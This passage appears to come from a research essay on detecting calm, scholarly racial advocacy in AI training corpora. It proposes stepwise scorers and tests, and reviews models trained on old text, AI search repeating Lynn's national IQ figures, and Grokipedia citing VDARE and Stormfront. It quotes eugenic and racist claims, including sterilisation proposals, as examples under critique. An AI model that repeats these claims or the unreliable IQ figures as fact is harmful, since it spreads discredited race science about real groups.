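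A text can also support a hierarchy without recommending one. Hicks (2024), in *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science*, explains this with implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for meaning a sentence conveys without stating it. In a society that already ranks races, a paper on average IQ can suggest that the ranking is natural, even if its author would reject that conclusion. A group of hereditarians wrote in a reply to Bird and colleagues that blaming such research for the Buffalo murders was like outlawing chemistry because terrorists make poisons. Hicks thinks authors can still be responsible for uses a reasonable scientist would have foreseen.

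Foreseeable use is a poor basis for scoring a document because it depends on who reads the paper and when, though editors and ethics boards can sensibly consider it. Lynn's table would probably count as harmful by that standard, and so might the figure in *Nature*.

### False, offensive or harmful

Much of this dispute is about whether a claim is true, but people also object that a claim is offensive or leads to harm. A scorer can easily confuse truth, offensiveness and harm, though texts exist with almost any combination of the three.

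| Text | Is the claim false? | Is it offensive? | Does it recommend harm to people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children inherit the muscles their parents built by exercise | Yes | No | No |
| Lynn's table of national IQs | Many figures are unreliable | To many readers | No |
| Durnford's essay | Its inference is unsound | Its tone is polite, its content is not | Yes |
| An Orveth woman's page swearing at the health board | No | Its language is | No |
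| The historian's account of Durnford | No | It reports offensive ideas | No |
| Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so the state should forbid such parents to have children | The premise is true | Its tone is polite, its content is not | Yes |

The Huntington's example could escape a rubric that tests for pseudoscience, as HarmFormer's does, because its genetics is correct. Larsen and colleagues compare belief in biological races to creationism and climate denial. That comparison may help a journal editor decide what to publish, but it groups racial claims with creationism, which doesn't call for subordinating anyone. A developer who also wants to remove false claims would do better to score them separately from advocacy.

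Scoring hereditarian work with separate questions also avoids giving the whole field one label. *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity* describes "hereditarian biological racism" as attributing group differences to unchangeable inherited qualities and placing a value on those differences. A paper may make the factual claim without the value judgement. Rindermann's advice on hiring goes further than either the claim or the judgement.

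Cofnas's article remains a hard case. It recommends free inquiry, which harms nobody directly, and supports education programmes tailored to the strengths of different groups. If schools assigned pupils to such programmes by race, many readers would call that harm, but Cofnas presents the programmes as help. Careful annotators could disagree about the article, and requiring a yes-or-no answer would hide their disagreement.

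### Old textbooks

A single label fits old scientific books even less well. The teacher John Scopes went on trial in 1925 for teaching evolution from George William Hunter's *A Civic Biology* (1914), an American high-school textbook. Most of the book covers ordinary school science, such as plants, digestion and infectious disease. But it also calls white people "the highest type of all" and recommends separating the sexes in asylums to stop families it considers degenerate from having children.

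Suppose a 400-page biology textbook from 1910 endorses sterilisation on five pages. A filter that scores the book by its highest-scoring passage would discard the other 395 pages as well, while one that averages the passage scores would keep the five pages that endorse sterilisation. Labelling each passage would describe the book better and let a developer handle those five pages separately.

Passage labels won't always separate advocacy from scholarship, because some early geneticists built ideas about race into the science itself. According to *The racist origins, racialist connotations, and purity assumptions*, William Bateson, who coined the word "genetics", avoided taking a position on Galton's plans for humanity but insisted that particular genes must identify biological types, including racial ones. A chapter built on that idea may never recommend harm. Its error is factual, and a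 harm scorer should probably not penalize it.

Blocking authors would be worse than labelling documents. Progress Educational Trust's *American Society of Human Genetics apologises for past leaders' role in eugenics* reports that the society has apologised for founders and past presidents who promoted eugenics. Blocking such authors could remove some of the basic literature of human genetics along with the advocacy.

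### How rarity lowers precision

Even a scorer that handled most of these cases well would have low precision because advocacy is so rare, though a second reader can raise that precision. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one page in 10,000 is scholarly advocacy, or 1,000 pages out of 10 million. A first reader, human or machine, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 800 of those pages and 99,990 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.8%.

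The second reader then checks only the flagged pages. It has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If the two readers' errors are independent, it confirms 720 of the 800 pieces of advocacy and about 2,000 of the harmless pages. Precision rises to

720 / (720 + 2,000) ≈ 26%

Overall recall falls to 72% because the second reader can reject advocacy that the first reader found but never sees the 200 pieces that the first reader missed.

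The same calculation is simpler with odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless pages. Each reader multiplies the odds by its recall divided by its false-positive rate, which is 80 for the first reader and 45 for the second:

(1 / 9,999) × 80 × 45 ≈ 0.36

Odds of 0.36 to 1 are a probability of about 26%. A precision of 90% requires odds of 9 to 1, so a third independent reader would need a ratio of about 25. The starting odds matter just as much. If advocacy were ten times as common, the same two readers would reach a precision of 78%, so a developer gets much higher precision from sources where advocacy is concentrated.

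Using a second reader also makes human checking realistic. At five minutes a page, one person would need about 8,400 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, to check everything the first reader flagged. Checking the 2,720 pages left after the second reader would take about six weeks.

The two classifiers' errors are unlikely to be independent. Both classifiers may have been trained from the same teacher model, or may be triggered by the same quoted sentence. The second classifier also receives only the pages that the first one flagged, which are unusual. A 2% false-positive rate measured on random web pages, mostly pages such as recipes and shop listings, is a poor guide to how often the second classifier will mistake a history of eugenics for advocacy. In the worst case, it flags every harmless page that the first one flagged, and precision stays below 1%.

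In a less extreme case, suppose that 10,000 of the first reader's false flags are histories, critiques and genetics papers, and that the second reader wrongly confirms 30% of these but only 2% of the rest. It then confirms 3,000 pages of scholarship and about 1,800 other harmless pages, and precision falls to 13%. The developer would remove about four pages of legitimate scholarship for each page of advocacy on the same subjects.

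## Building and testing a scorer that recognises endorsement

A second reader is of little use if it confuses histories with advocacy, so it has to follow a page's argument and work out who is making it. A language model can read the page and grade it directly, or it can answer several small questions whose answers a rule then combines. Using small questions suits a text like Durnford's essay because none of them has to concern tone, and because a person can see which answer was wrong.

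The steps below are a proposal that nobody appears to have tested on scholarly advocacy. They draw on published methods, which researchers tested mainly on posts, comments and other short texts.

1. Find the claims that the page makes or reports about groups of people.
2. Decide who holds each claim: the author, a source the author quotes, or an opponent.
3. Find the normative step, if there is one, and write down what it recommends.
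4. Check the factual premises and the cited sources.
5. Combine the answers into separate scores for topic, stance and recommended harm.

### The closest published scorer

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) splits hate speech detection into ten yes-or-no questions. One is whether the text promotes denying a group's rights or excluding it, and another is whether the speaker endorses the hateful message or is quoting, joking or criticising. The others cover features such as slurs, threats and blaming a group for social problems. A language model answers each question in a separate call, so that one answer can't influence the others. A decision tree, a short set of branching rules learned from labelled examples, then turns the ten answers into a verdict.

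The researchers compared this checklist with asking the same model directly whether a text was hate speech. The table gives the results for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model on five test sets. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test set | Direct question | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| ETHOS (social media) | 0.834 | 0.912 |
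| HateCheck (constructed test sentences) | 0.877 | 0.956 |
| HateXplain (social media) | 0.625 | 0.802 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (broad collection) | 0.686 | 0.796 |
| Stormfront (forum posts) | 0.815 | 0.921 |

Most of the other models improved too, but the smallest, with one billion parameters, gained little or got worse. The comparison somewhat favours the checklist, because its prompts contained worked examples and its tree was trained on other labelled datasets, while the direct question had neither.

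The questions would transfer to essays better than the tree would, because a tree trained on forum posts learns which answers indicate hatred in forum posts. Across datasets, the trees relied most on the questions about dehumanising language, wishes of harm, slurs, endorsement and incitement to violence. Of these, only endorsement is clearly present in Durnford's essay. The answer to the question about denying rights is plainly yes for Durnford, but that question was not among the five most influential.

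A developer could write the rule by hand instead. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), which evaluates a model built for structured decisions, derives fixed rules from each dataset's documentation before running the test. One rule counts a text as hate only if the conduct is intentional, which excludes mere reporting or rejection. The text must also either support a clearly hateful entity or express something like derogation or threats towards people the policy covers. A comparable rule for advocacy might require that the page makes a claim about a group, that the author holds it, and that the author recommends harm to the group. Anyone can inspect such a rule, but errors compound across its requirements. If the scorer judges each of the three correctly for 90% of advocacy, and the errors are independent, it catches only 0.9³, or about 73%.

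### Finding the claims and who holds them

In Durnford's essay, the first step should find three claims: Orveth pupils lag behind, the lag is hereditary, and the state should prevent Orveth births. It should also find the last two in the historian's account. This step is easy when the author names the group, but harder when the author writes "households of this type" or "certain districts" instead.

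Definitions in the prompt may help. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model to label reports of antisemitic incidents. In one example, GPT-4o missed the antisemitism when given only a description of the incident, but labelled it correctly once the prompt defined specific types of harm. Overall, definitions helped most with rhetoric, such as old antisemitic tropes, while examples helped most with physical acts. A prompt for essays could define "hereditary inferiority" or "demographic replacement" instead of asking about racism in general. But the study used short reports, and the models still had much room for improvement.

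The second step rests on the difference between using and mentioning hateful words. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* tested GPT-4 on hateful statements and on replies that opposed them. The model mistook 20% of the replies for uses of the hateful language, but only 4% of the hateful statements for mentions. When asked only whether a text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies. The researchers then added a definition of the distinction, a few examples and an instruction to reason step by step to the prompt. This cut wrong flags to 1.6%, while the share of hate speech caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The improvement justifies a few extra lines of prompt, although newer models may need them less.

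The remaining errors are a problem for historians, who quote at length and often criticise mildly. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of replies with quotation marks and 7% of those without. This is weak evidence, because the percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks, but a similar gap appeared in a larger test on misinformation. In that test, replies that called a claim a lie or fake were less likely to be wrongly flagged than replies that disagreed mildly. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 12% of replies defending Jewish people, but under 1% of those defending migrants.

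Admirers can quote eugenicists too, so the scorer should also classify whether the author accepts, rejects or merely reports each claim, with "unclear" as an option. Sometimes the evidence for this is outside the text. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) found that the same structured-decision model, Jev, was competitive in some settings but struggled when an author's stance depended on the surrounding conversation. A chapter from an anthology of primary sources poses a similar problem if the editor's introduction is in another file.

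### Finding the normative step

The closest research to the third step is on stance detection, which labels a text as for, against or neutral towards a stated target. For Durnford, the target would be "the state should prevent Orveth births". Researchers supply the target in most stance experiments, but here the scorer would have to write it.

The most encouraging result comes from Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They trained a small classifier, with 355 million parameters, on 1,898 documents about controversial questions and tested it on new topics. Its F1 score, averaged over the three labels, was 0.889. It scored 0.973 on neutral documents and about 0.85 on documents that took a side, and most errors confused one side with the other. The neutral score may be inflated, because the researchers built the neutral set separately, from Wikipedia pages, and the classifier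 may partly have learned to recognise Wikipedia. If so, it could label an article written in an academic style as neutral, whatever the article recommended.

Older general-purpose models did much worse. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) tested five on posts from a debating website. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, while guessing between two equally common sides would score about 0.5. The models also used the difficulty of the prose as a clue to the author's opinion. For instance, they tended to associate simple writing with support for marijuana, though they showed little such bias on abortion. These models, such as GPT-3.5, are now far out of date, but the same error is worth checking for in newer ones.

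Formal prose may be harder to classify. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets* (2025) found stance harder to detect in companies' official filings than in their conversational earnings calls. The filings were also full of numbers, so formality was not the only difference.

Authors like Salter leave the recommendation unstated. Su and colleagues found that detection improved when they supplied the missing steps of an argument, which suggests having the scorer write out the conclusion a text leads to and then decide whether the author is committed to it. But a model told to look for a recommendation may invent one for an ordinary genetics paper. The prompt could require it to quote the sentences that convey the recommendation, or answer "none". A reviewer could then see that the recommendation attributed to Salter rests on words such as "loses", and decide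 whether they are enough to support it.

### Checking premises and citations

Mendu and colleagues note that automatic claim checking usually means identifying a claim, gathering its context and verifying it. In the use-and-mention experiments, GPT-4 recognised 92% of false statements as misinformation and wrongly flagged 10% of the replies that corrected them. The false statements included many familiar claims about Covid vaccines. Few fact-checkers have written about school records in the Orveth districts, so accuracy on an obscure essay about them would probably be lower.

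A document can also be advocacy even if its premises are true, and Durnford's school records may be accurate. Yang and colleagues built documents that argued one side of a question using only claims their sources supported. Two people checked 252 of the documents and, after review, judged every one both factually supported and clearly one-sided, so a claim checker would have passed them all.

Checking the citations means asking whether each source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether a journal has retracted it, and whether the sources merely cite one another. Software can easily find retractions with a list such as the Retraction Watch database, and sources that cite one another with a citation database. It would have difficulty checking whether a source supports the claim, because many old books and articles are not available in full. Retraction lists can identify the *Psychological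 Science* paper that used Lynn's figures, but not *IQ and the Wealth of Nations*, because journals cannot retract books. Historians also cite retracted papers, often to explain why the papers failed. A bad source is therefore a reason to examine a claim, but not evidence of the author's stance.

How much any of these checks would improve a harm score is unknown.

### Keeping the scores apart

The last step produces three scores. The topic score shows which group the claims concern, and the stance score shows whether the author endorses, reports or rejects the recommendation. The score for recommended harm could range from 0 to 3, where 0 is no harm, 1 is worse treatment, 2 is the loss of a basic right and 3 is violence.

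| Text | Topic | Stance | Recommended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Orveth insult | Orveth | Endorses | 2 or 3, since "put a stop to it" is vague |
| Durnford's essay | Orveth | Endorses | 2 |
| The historian's account | Orveth | Reports critically | 0 |
| Lynn's table of national IQs | Many nations | Asserts facts, recommends nothing | 0 |
| Mill's sentence on despotism | "Barbarians" | Endorses | 2 |
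| The proposal to forbid births to parents with Huntington's disease | People with a genetic disease | Endorses | 2 |

The rule does not use the result of the fact check, because otherwise the Huntington's proposal would benefit from its correct genetics. Topic alone never counts against a page. The scorer rates a long book like *On Liberty* by passage, using the rest of the chapter as context.

Models are unreliable when they score texts directly. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models judge how strongly texts supported or opposed values such as benevolence, on a scale from −10 to 10. When the models rated each text directly, the ratings had an average variance of 12.6, and for 48% of items the models disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value. Having the models rank texts against one another, then calculating scores from the rankings, reduced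 the variance to 2.1 and the disagreements to 29%. These scores also matched human labels better.

For two texts *i* and *j* with strengths θ<sub>*i*</sub> and θ<sub>*j*</sub>, their method assumes

P(*i* ranks above *j*) = e<sup>θ<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / (e<sup>θ<sub>*i*</sub></sup> + e<sup>θ<sub>*j*</sub></sup>)

so a text that is stronger by 1 should win about 73% of comparisons. A developer could keep ten reference passages, from a neutral history to an open call for expulsion, and ask which of two texts recommends the more serious harm. This might separate a 2 from a 3 more consistently than a written rubric, at the price of ten comparisons per document. A 29% rate of disagreement is still high, though, and comparing texts would not remove a bias that all the models share.

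### Source lists

Checking a web address against a list of known outlets takes almost no computing time, much less than any of this, and a magazine that has published racial advocacy for twenty years will probably publish more. Lists are also useful for finding examples. If a fifth of the pages on a listed site are advocacy, and a scorer catches 80% of advocacy and wrongly flags 1% of other pages, about 95% of its flags on that site will be correct, compared with less than 1% of the same scorer's flags on the open web.

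The list misses essays reposted at new addresses, such as a copy of a VDARE article on a general blogging platform or a scan of Stoddard in a document library. Matching the text against known essays would catch exact copies and light edits, but not a paraphrase. Somebody also has to update the list as magazines move and new ones appear.

A list of sites can also flag pages that don't endorse race science, such as an interview with a critic, a book review or an old court judgment hosted on a site that publishes it. A classifier trained on pages labelled by site may learn to recognise the site's menus and house style, then miss the same argument elsewhere. It is safer to run listed pages through the stepwise scorer without identifying their source, so that the score depends on their content.

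### A test with four cells

To find out whether a scorer responds to endorsement or to tone, a researcher needs texts that differ in only one of the two. Each set in the test would contain four versions of the same material.

| | Endorsement | Critical discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Orveth children do badly at school, and thirty years of extra lessons haven't helped. It must run in families. The government should stop Orveth parents having more children. | Durnford says Orveth children do badly at school because it runs in families, and he wants the government to stop their parents having more. He's wrong. The lessons are in a language most of them don't speak. |
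| Scholarly | The deficit in attainment in the Orveth districts has persisted through thirty years of remedial instruction (Hale, 1929). It is evidently hereditary, and a prudent state will prevent further births in Orveth households. | Durnford (1938) attributes the deficit in attainment in the Orveth districts to heredity and recommends that the state prevent further births. The inference is unsound, since few pupils speak the language of instruction. |

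The plain endorsement keeps the argument and adds no abuse. Using the Orveth insult instead would change both, so a difference in scores could come from either change. The reference to Hale causes a similar but smaller problem, so some sets should omit it. A readability formula, such as the one Dubreuil and colleagues used, can confirm that the registers differ and that the two scholarly versions are about equally hard to read. Real test passages would have to be much longer, and some would need the recommendation near the end.

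Two measures summarise the result:

tone gap = mean score of plain endorsement − mean score of scholarly endorsement

stance separation = mean score of scholarly endorsement − mean score of scholarly discussion

A good scorer has a tone gap near zero and a large stance separation. Either number can be misleading on its own. For example, a scorer that gave every text a 5 would have no tone gap, but it would also have no stance separation. The table gives illustrative figures for three imaginary scorers that grade harm from 0 to 10.

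| Scorer | Plain endorsement | Scholarly endorsement | Plain discussion | Scholarly discussion | Tone gap | Stance separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to rudeness | 5.8 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Responds to subject | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Responds to endorsement | 8.1 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

Only the third scorer is of much use, because the first would pass Durnford's writing and the second would delete his critics' writing. The third still penalises the scholarly version slightly less.

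Neither measure uses the plain discussion cell, but it helps explain a tone gap. If scholarly wording lowered the scores for endorsement and discussion equally, the scorer would only be responding to register, and a lower threshold for academic pages might correct the gap. In the first row, scholarly wording lowers the discussion score by 2.8 points and the endorsement score by 4.5, so it hides part of the endorsement itself. The plain discussion cell also shows whether a scorer penalises replies to advocacy that are written in everyday language.

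If the differences between paired scores had a standard deviation of 2.5, 200 sets would give a margin of error of about 0.35 points for the tone gap. The third scorer's gap of 0.8 would then be real but small. Sets about the same argument are not independent, so the margin should be calculated by resampling whole topics, as Yang and colleagues did for their comparisons. Averages also hide individual failures. If scores for scholarly endorsement varied around 7.3 with a standard deviation of 2, about a quarter of those essays would fall below a threshold of 6. A report on the test should therefore give pass rates as well as means, and should give both separately for each target group because GPT-4's errors varied so much between groups.

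### Training on the pairs

The same pairs could teach a scorer to ignore tone. Let *p* and *s* be the plain and scholarly versions of a text, *y* the label they share, and *f* the scorer. Training would minimise

(*f*(*p*) − *y*)² + (*f*(*s*) − *y*)² + λ(*f*(*p*) − *f*(*s*))²

The first two terms reward correct scores. The third penalises any difference between the versions' scores, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The third term needs no labels, so a developer could apply it to thousands of ungraded pairs. It would be useless on its own, because a scorer that gave every text the same number would incur no penalty. The labelled pairs of endorsement and discussion prevent the scorer from doing this.

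Yang and colleagues similarly paired each training document with an encyclopedia-style paraphrase. They kept each pair together when splitting the data, so the classifier never trained on a paraphrase of a test document. Their score of 0.889 doesn't show how much the paraphrases contributed. The formula above remains untested on scholarly advocacy.

Writing thousands of pairs by hand would be expensive, so a developer would probably use a language model, which can introduce its own cues into the text. A model with safety training may soften an endorsement or add a disclaimer. If it changes "the state should" to "some have argued that the state should", the text becomes discussion but is still labelled as endorsement. And if the endorsements are machine-written while the discussions are real histories, a classifier can do well by recognising machine prose. The Wikipedia pages in Yang and colleagues'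 neutral set could have caused the same problem.

To reduce the risk, the same model should write all four cells, people should check that each version still has its intended stance, and human writers should supply some of the pairs. The final test must use real essays and real histories. If stance separation is 5 points on machine-written sets but only 1 point on real documents, the scorer has learned the cues.

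### Cost at corpus scale

Running the large model only on doubtful pages that a small classifier picks out keeps the cost down. If there are *N* documents, the small classifier costs *c* per document, the large model costs *C*, and a share *u* goes on to the large model, then

total cost = *N*(*c* + *uC*)

The table applies this to 500 million passages, using the speeds that Arnett and colleagues measured for Celadon and Llama. It assumes that answering each question takes as long as producing one label with Llama.

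| Method | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Celadon on everything | 420 |
| Celadon, then one Llama label for 3% | 930 |
| Celadon, then one Llama label for 10% | 2,100 |
| Celadon, then ten questions for 3% | 5,500 |
| One Llama label for everything | 17,000 |
| Ten questions for everything | 170,000 |

The timings in *xList-Hate* give a similar compute time for the questions. Girón and colleagues ran the 24-billion-parameter model on a single workstation card, and it took 1.24 seconds per text to answer all ten. At that rate, the 15 million texts in that 3% would take about 5,200 hours. Their texts were mostly short posts, so full essays would take longer. Stopping early would save some of this time, since a page that makes no claim about a group needs no further questions.

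The difficult part is deciding which pages are doubtful enough to need a human label. Delaval and colleagues accepted a comment as harmless if GPT-4o-mini classified it as non-toxic or gave it a toxicity score of 3 or less out of 10. This rule settled about 90% of the comments, and a person labelled the rest. In a check on 500 comments, the automatic labels agreed with the human ones. The rule was sensible for forum comments, but applying it to essays would mean accepting the classifier's labels where they are most likely to be wrong, because a toxicity model may label Durnford harmless with high confidence.

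Selecting pages by topic would be safer than selecting them by harm score. The small classifier would send the large model every page about heredity and group differences, state control of births or the removal of a people, however low its harm score. Small classifiers recognise subjects fairly well, and the share of pages is manageable. In FineWeb, Mendu and colleagues' prompt labelled about 2.7% of pages as either discussing or promoting ideological harm. A developer can test the selection by planting 200 known essays in the corpus and counting how many reach the large model.

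The large model should not be given the first score, to help keep its errors independent of the first scorer's. Arnett and colleagues took the same precaution when they asked Llama to write a content warning. They withheld Celadon's categories to avoid influencing it, and they allowed it to answer that a text was not toxic after all.

### Annotators and disagreement

Testing and training the scorer both require annotators who can recognise bad genetics and know how eugenicists wrote, so crowd workers who see one paragraph for a few seconds are a poor choice. The two annotators who labelled pages for Mendu and colleagues each had more than five years' experience of assessing such harms, and they discussed their disagreements and used them to refine the guidelines. A sensible panel for scholarly advocacy might include a historian of eugenics, a geneticist and somebody from a group that such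 writing targets.

Experts still disagree, sometimes about definitions. Halevy and colleagues therefore used only types of incident that two rival definitions of antisemitism both cover. They also used specific labels, such as "condoning terrorism", because broad ones like "harmful" produce more disagreement. Keeping to clear cases makes a test easier to interpret, but the scores then don't measure performance on contested ones. A test of the stepwise scorer could use a clear set and a contested set, with separate results for each. Cofnas's article on free inquiry would go in the contested set.

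Delaval and colleagues argue for a few qualified annotators instead of a majority vote, because a vote can erase the view of a minority who recognise a harm that others miss. Their main annotator relabelled 500 comments and agreed with the earlier labels 97 to 98% of the time, though almost 10% of the new labels were "maybe". A second annotator agreed with the first on 90%. They conclude that no classifier could do much better than about 90% on their data. That doesn't quite follow, since a model trained on one person's labels could match them more closely than a colleague does by learning that person's habits and copying their opinions on the hard cases.

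For the stepwise scorer, annotators should answer the same questions as the model and mark the sentences they based their answers on. The published results should include each annotator's answers and report how often annotators agreed on each question before discussing it. If all five annotators find the recommendation in an essay but only three think the author accepts it, a single label of "harmful" would hide that disagreement. A scorer that returned 0.6 for endorsement would reflect their answers better than one that returned 1.

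## What models learn from such text

A scorer like this is worth building only if training on calm advocacy changes a model's behaviour. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, so the evidence has to come from related cases.

### Models trained only on old text

Several groups now train language models only on text from before a chosen date, partly to see whether a model can predict later events or discoveries. Polite racism is common in such a corpus, and most of the later criticism of it is missing.

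The largest of these models, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and case law. Grant, Stoddard and Cox all published before that date, though the announcement doesn't list the titles in the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries. Galton's *Hereditary Genius* was published in that period, and Grant's book came out after it.

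The developers say little about harmful output. Levine and colleagues write only two sentences on it, saying that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and can therefore offend users. Luo and colleagues say much the same of TypewriterLM, add that larger models of this kind may pose risks to society, and promise warnings and guardrails with future releases. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. They plan a "responsible access framework" for sensitive historical content, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev. None of these statements covers how often a model expresses racist views, or in what tone.

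In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models, the largest with 349 million parameters, on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, and prompted two of them with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". Both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model produced a hostile stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model wrote in the style of a demographic survey. It put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000, but three lines later wrote that the whole province had once had 82,000 Jews, 30% of them in the east and 11% in the west. The two totals contradict each other, and the percentages leave 59% of the 82,000 unaccounted for.

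So a very small model can learn the form of a statistical argument about a people without learning reliable statistics. But this is one sample from each model, and the prompt named the topic. The smaller model's column is also worse by the test of endorsement, because it says that Jews should not hold office, while the published excerpt from the larger model contains no recommendation.

Kocur also measured what the largest model writes when the prompt names no group. Of 2,577 continuations, 320 mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group anyway. Kocur read 32 of these at random and judged 3 prejudiced, or 9%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 24%. If the 32 are typical, a little over 1% of all the continuations were prejudiced, which is low for a model trained on a corpus that contains antisemitic and colonial writing "in quantity".

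Five current language models judged nearly the same set of continuations, and the share they rated as prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. Kocur therefore relied on the hand count. The advice that comes with the release is not to give the public access to any such model without a filter and a clear explanation of what it is.

### What post-training leaves in place

All of Kocur's samples come from base models, which only continue a text. Post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, brought modern judgments into talkie. Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. A polite answer about race from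 the chat version could therefore come from Claude's influence.

TypewriterLM's post-training brings in less from modern sources. Luo and colleagues trained it on an answer only if nearly every word in that answer appeared in a passage from before 1914, although modern models wrote many of the questions and helped choose the answers. TypewriterLM would still be the better of the two for testing whether the attitudes of an old corpus survive in a chatbot.

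Some of talkie's period outlook does survive. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people predict how a chatbot would judge situations such as a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her. Half predicted talkie's judgments and half GPT-5.5's. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

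The experiment was about morals in general, not race. The researchers selected one answer from talkie for each situation, favouring clear and coherent ones, and they warn that the answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed. A model trained on surviving print reflects the views of people whose work was published.

Models trained on old text can't isolate the effect of advocacy. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design but on FineWeb, and compared the two on knowledge, language and arithmetic. Comparing their answers about ethnic groups would be interesting but wouldn't isolate advocacy, because the two corpora differ in almost everything, including subjects, spelling and scanning errors. Ranke-4B offers a closer comparison, because its 1913 and 1929 versions come from the same project and differ by sixteen years of text. Those years include the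 work of Grant and Stoddard, but also the First World War, which could also affect the model's answers.

### National IQ figures in AI search

Widely used products have repeated race science too. In 2024 Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at HOPE not hate, asked Google for the average IQ of various countries. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave figures derived from Lynn's work, whose samples were often tiny or unrepresentative. According to People of Color in Tech (2024), Wired repeated the searches and found that Microsoft's Copilot and the search engine Perplexity also drew on his work.

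Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* reports that Google replied that AI Overviews are meant to link to good sources, but that for some queries "there may not be a lot of high quality web content". Microsoft also pointed to a lack of good information on the web.

This explanation is partly right. Lynn's table has a number for every country, while his critics mostly explain why such numbers are unreliable. Pages that copy Lynn will therefore match a search for the average IQ of El Salvador much better than pages that refute him. But even without good pages, a product could answer that no reliable figure exists. The products have changed a great deal since 2024, so these results don't show what they do now.

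Answers from AI search products are little evidence of what a model learned in pretraining. These products use retrieval, in which software finds pages relevant to the user's question and adds passages from them to the model's prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages. It could therefore copy a number from Lynn's table out of a retrieved page even if the table was not in its training data. If the retrieved pages were good, it might give a careful answer even if it had memorised the whole table.

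Asking the same questions with search switched off would help show whether a model learned the figures in training or found them through search. El Salvador is a useful test case because its IQ figure of 84 was estimated from figures for other countries. A model that answers 84 without searching has very probably learned the number from Lynn and Vanhanen's list or from something that copied it. If it also reproduced several other such estimates, there would be little doubt, though a tester would need to check the answers against each edition of the list.

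### Grokipedia's sources

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's Grok models wrote its articles or adapted them from Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 articles, nearly the whole site, within three days of the launch. They found 107 citations to VDARE, 42 to Stormfront and 227 to The Unz Review, which they group with anti-immigration, antisemitic and anti-Muslim sites. Wikipedia cited none of these more than once.

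These numbers are small for a site of that size. In a preview of the results for Indicator, Mantzarlis wrote that 2.6 million citations, or 6.0% of the total, went to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have restricted. That implies a total of about 43 million citations, so roughly one in 400,000 was to VDARE. A citation also isn't an endorsement, since an article about VDARE, for example, has good reason to cite it.

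Triedman and Mantzarlis say that Grokipedia cites such sites without commenting on their reliability. Grokipedia articles that carry no notice of adaptation from Wikipedia tend to cover politics, history and society. Of these, 11.7% cited at least one source that Wikipedia has blacklisted for any reason, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. On subjects that Wikipedia marks as controversial, Grokipedia's figure was 21.7%.

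As with AI search, we can't tell from the citations what Grok's weights contain. The articles read like text written with sources at hand, and xAI has not published how it made them. Two Grok models rated Salter's argument highly reliable with no sources in the prompt. This is slightly better evidence of what those models learned, though nobody has established that they wrote Grokipedia.

### How machine-written articles return to a corpus

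Grokipedia's articles can easily end up in the training data of the next model. An address list that blocks VDARE won't block an encyclopedia that cites it. The articles are long and impersonal, a style that raised scores in the Wikipedia rewriting experiment. Software that extracts the main text of a page may drop the footnotes, leaving no visible sign that a claim came from VDARE. A developer can block Grokipedia's own address with a single entry, but copies exist elsewhere, including the download that Triedman and Mantzarlis released for research, which anybody can add to a corpus.

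They also found that Grokipedia cited Grok, with 1,050 links to Grok conversations that X users had shared. The article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt supports one of its opening sentences with a conversation in which the user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis". It is the same circular citation as that of Pell and Hale, except that a language model is citing its own output.

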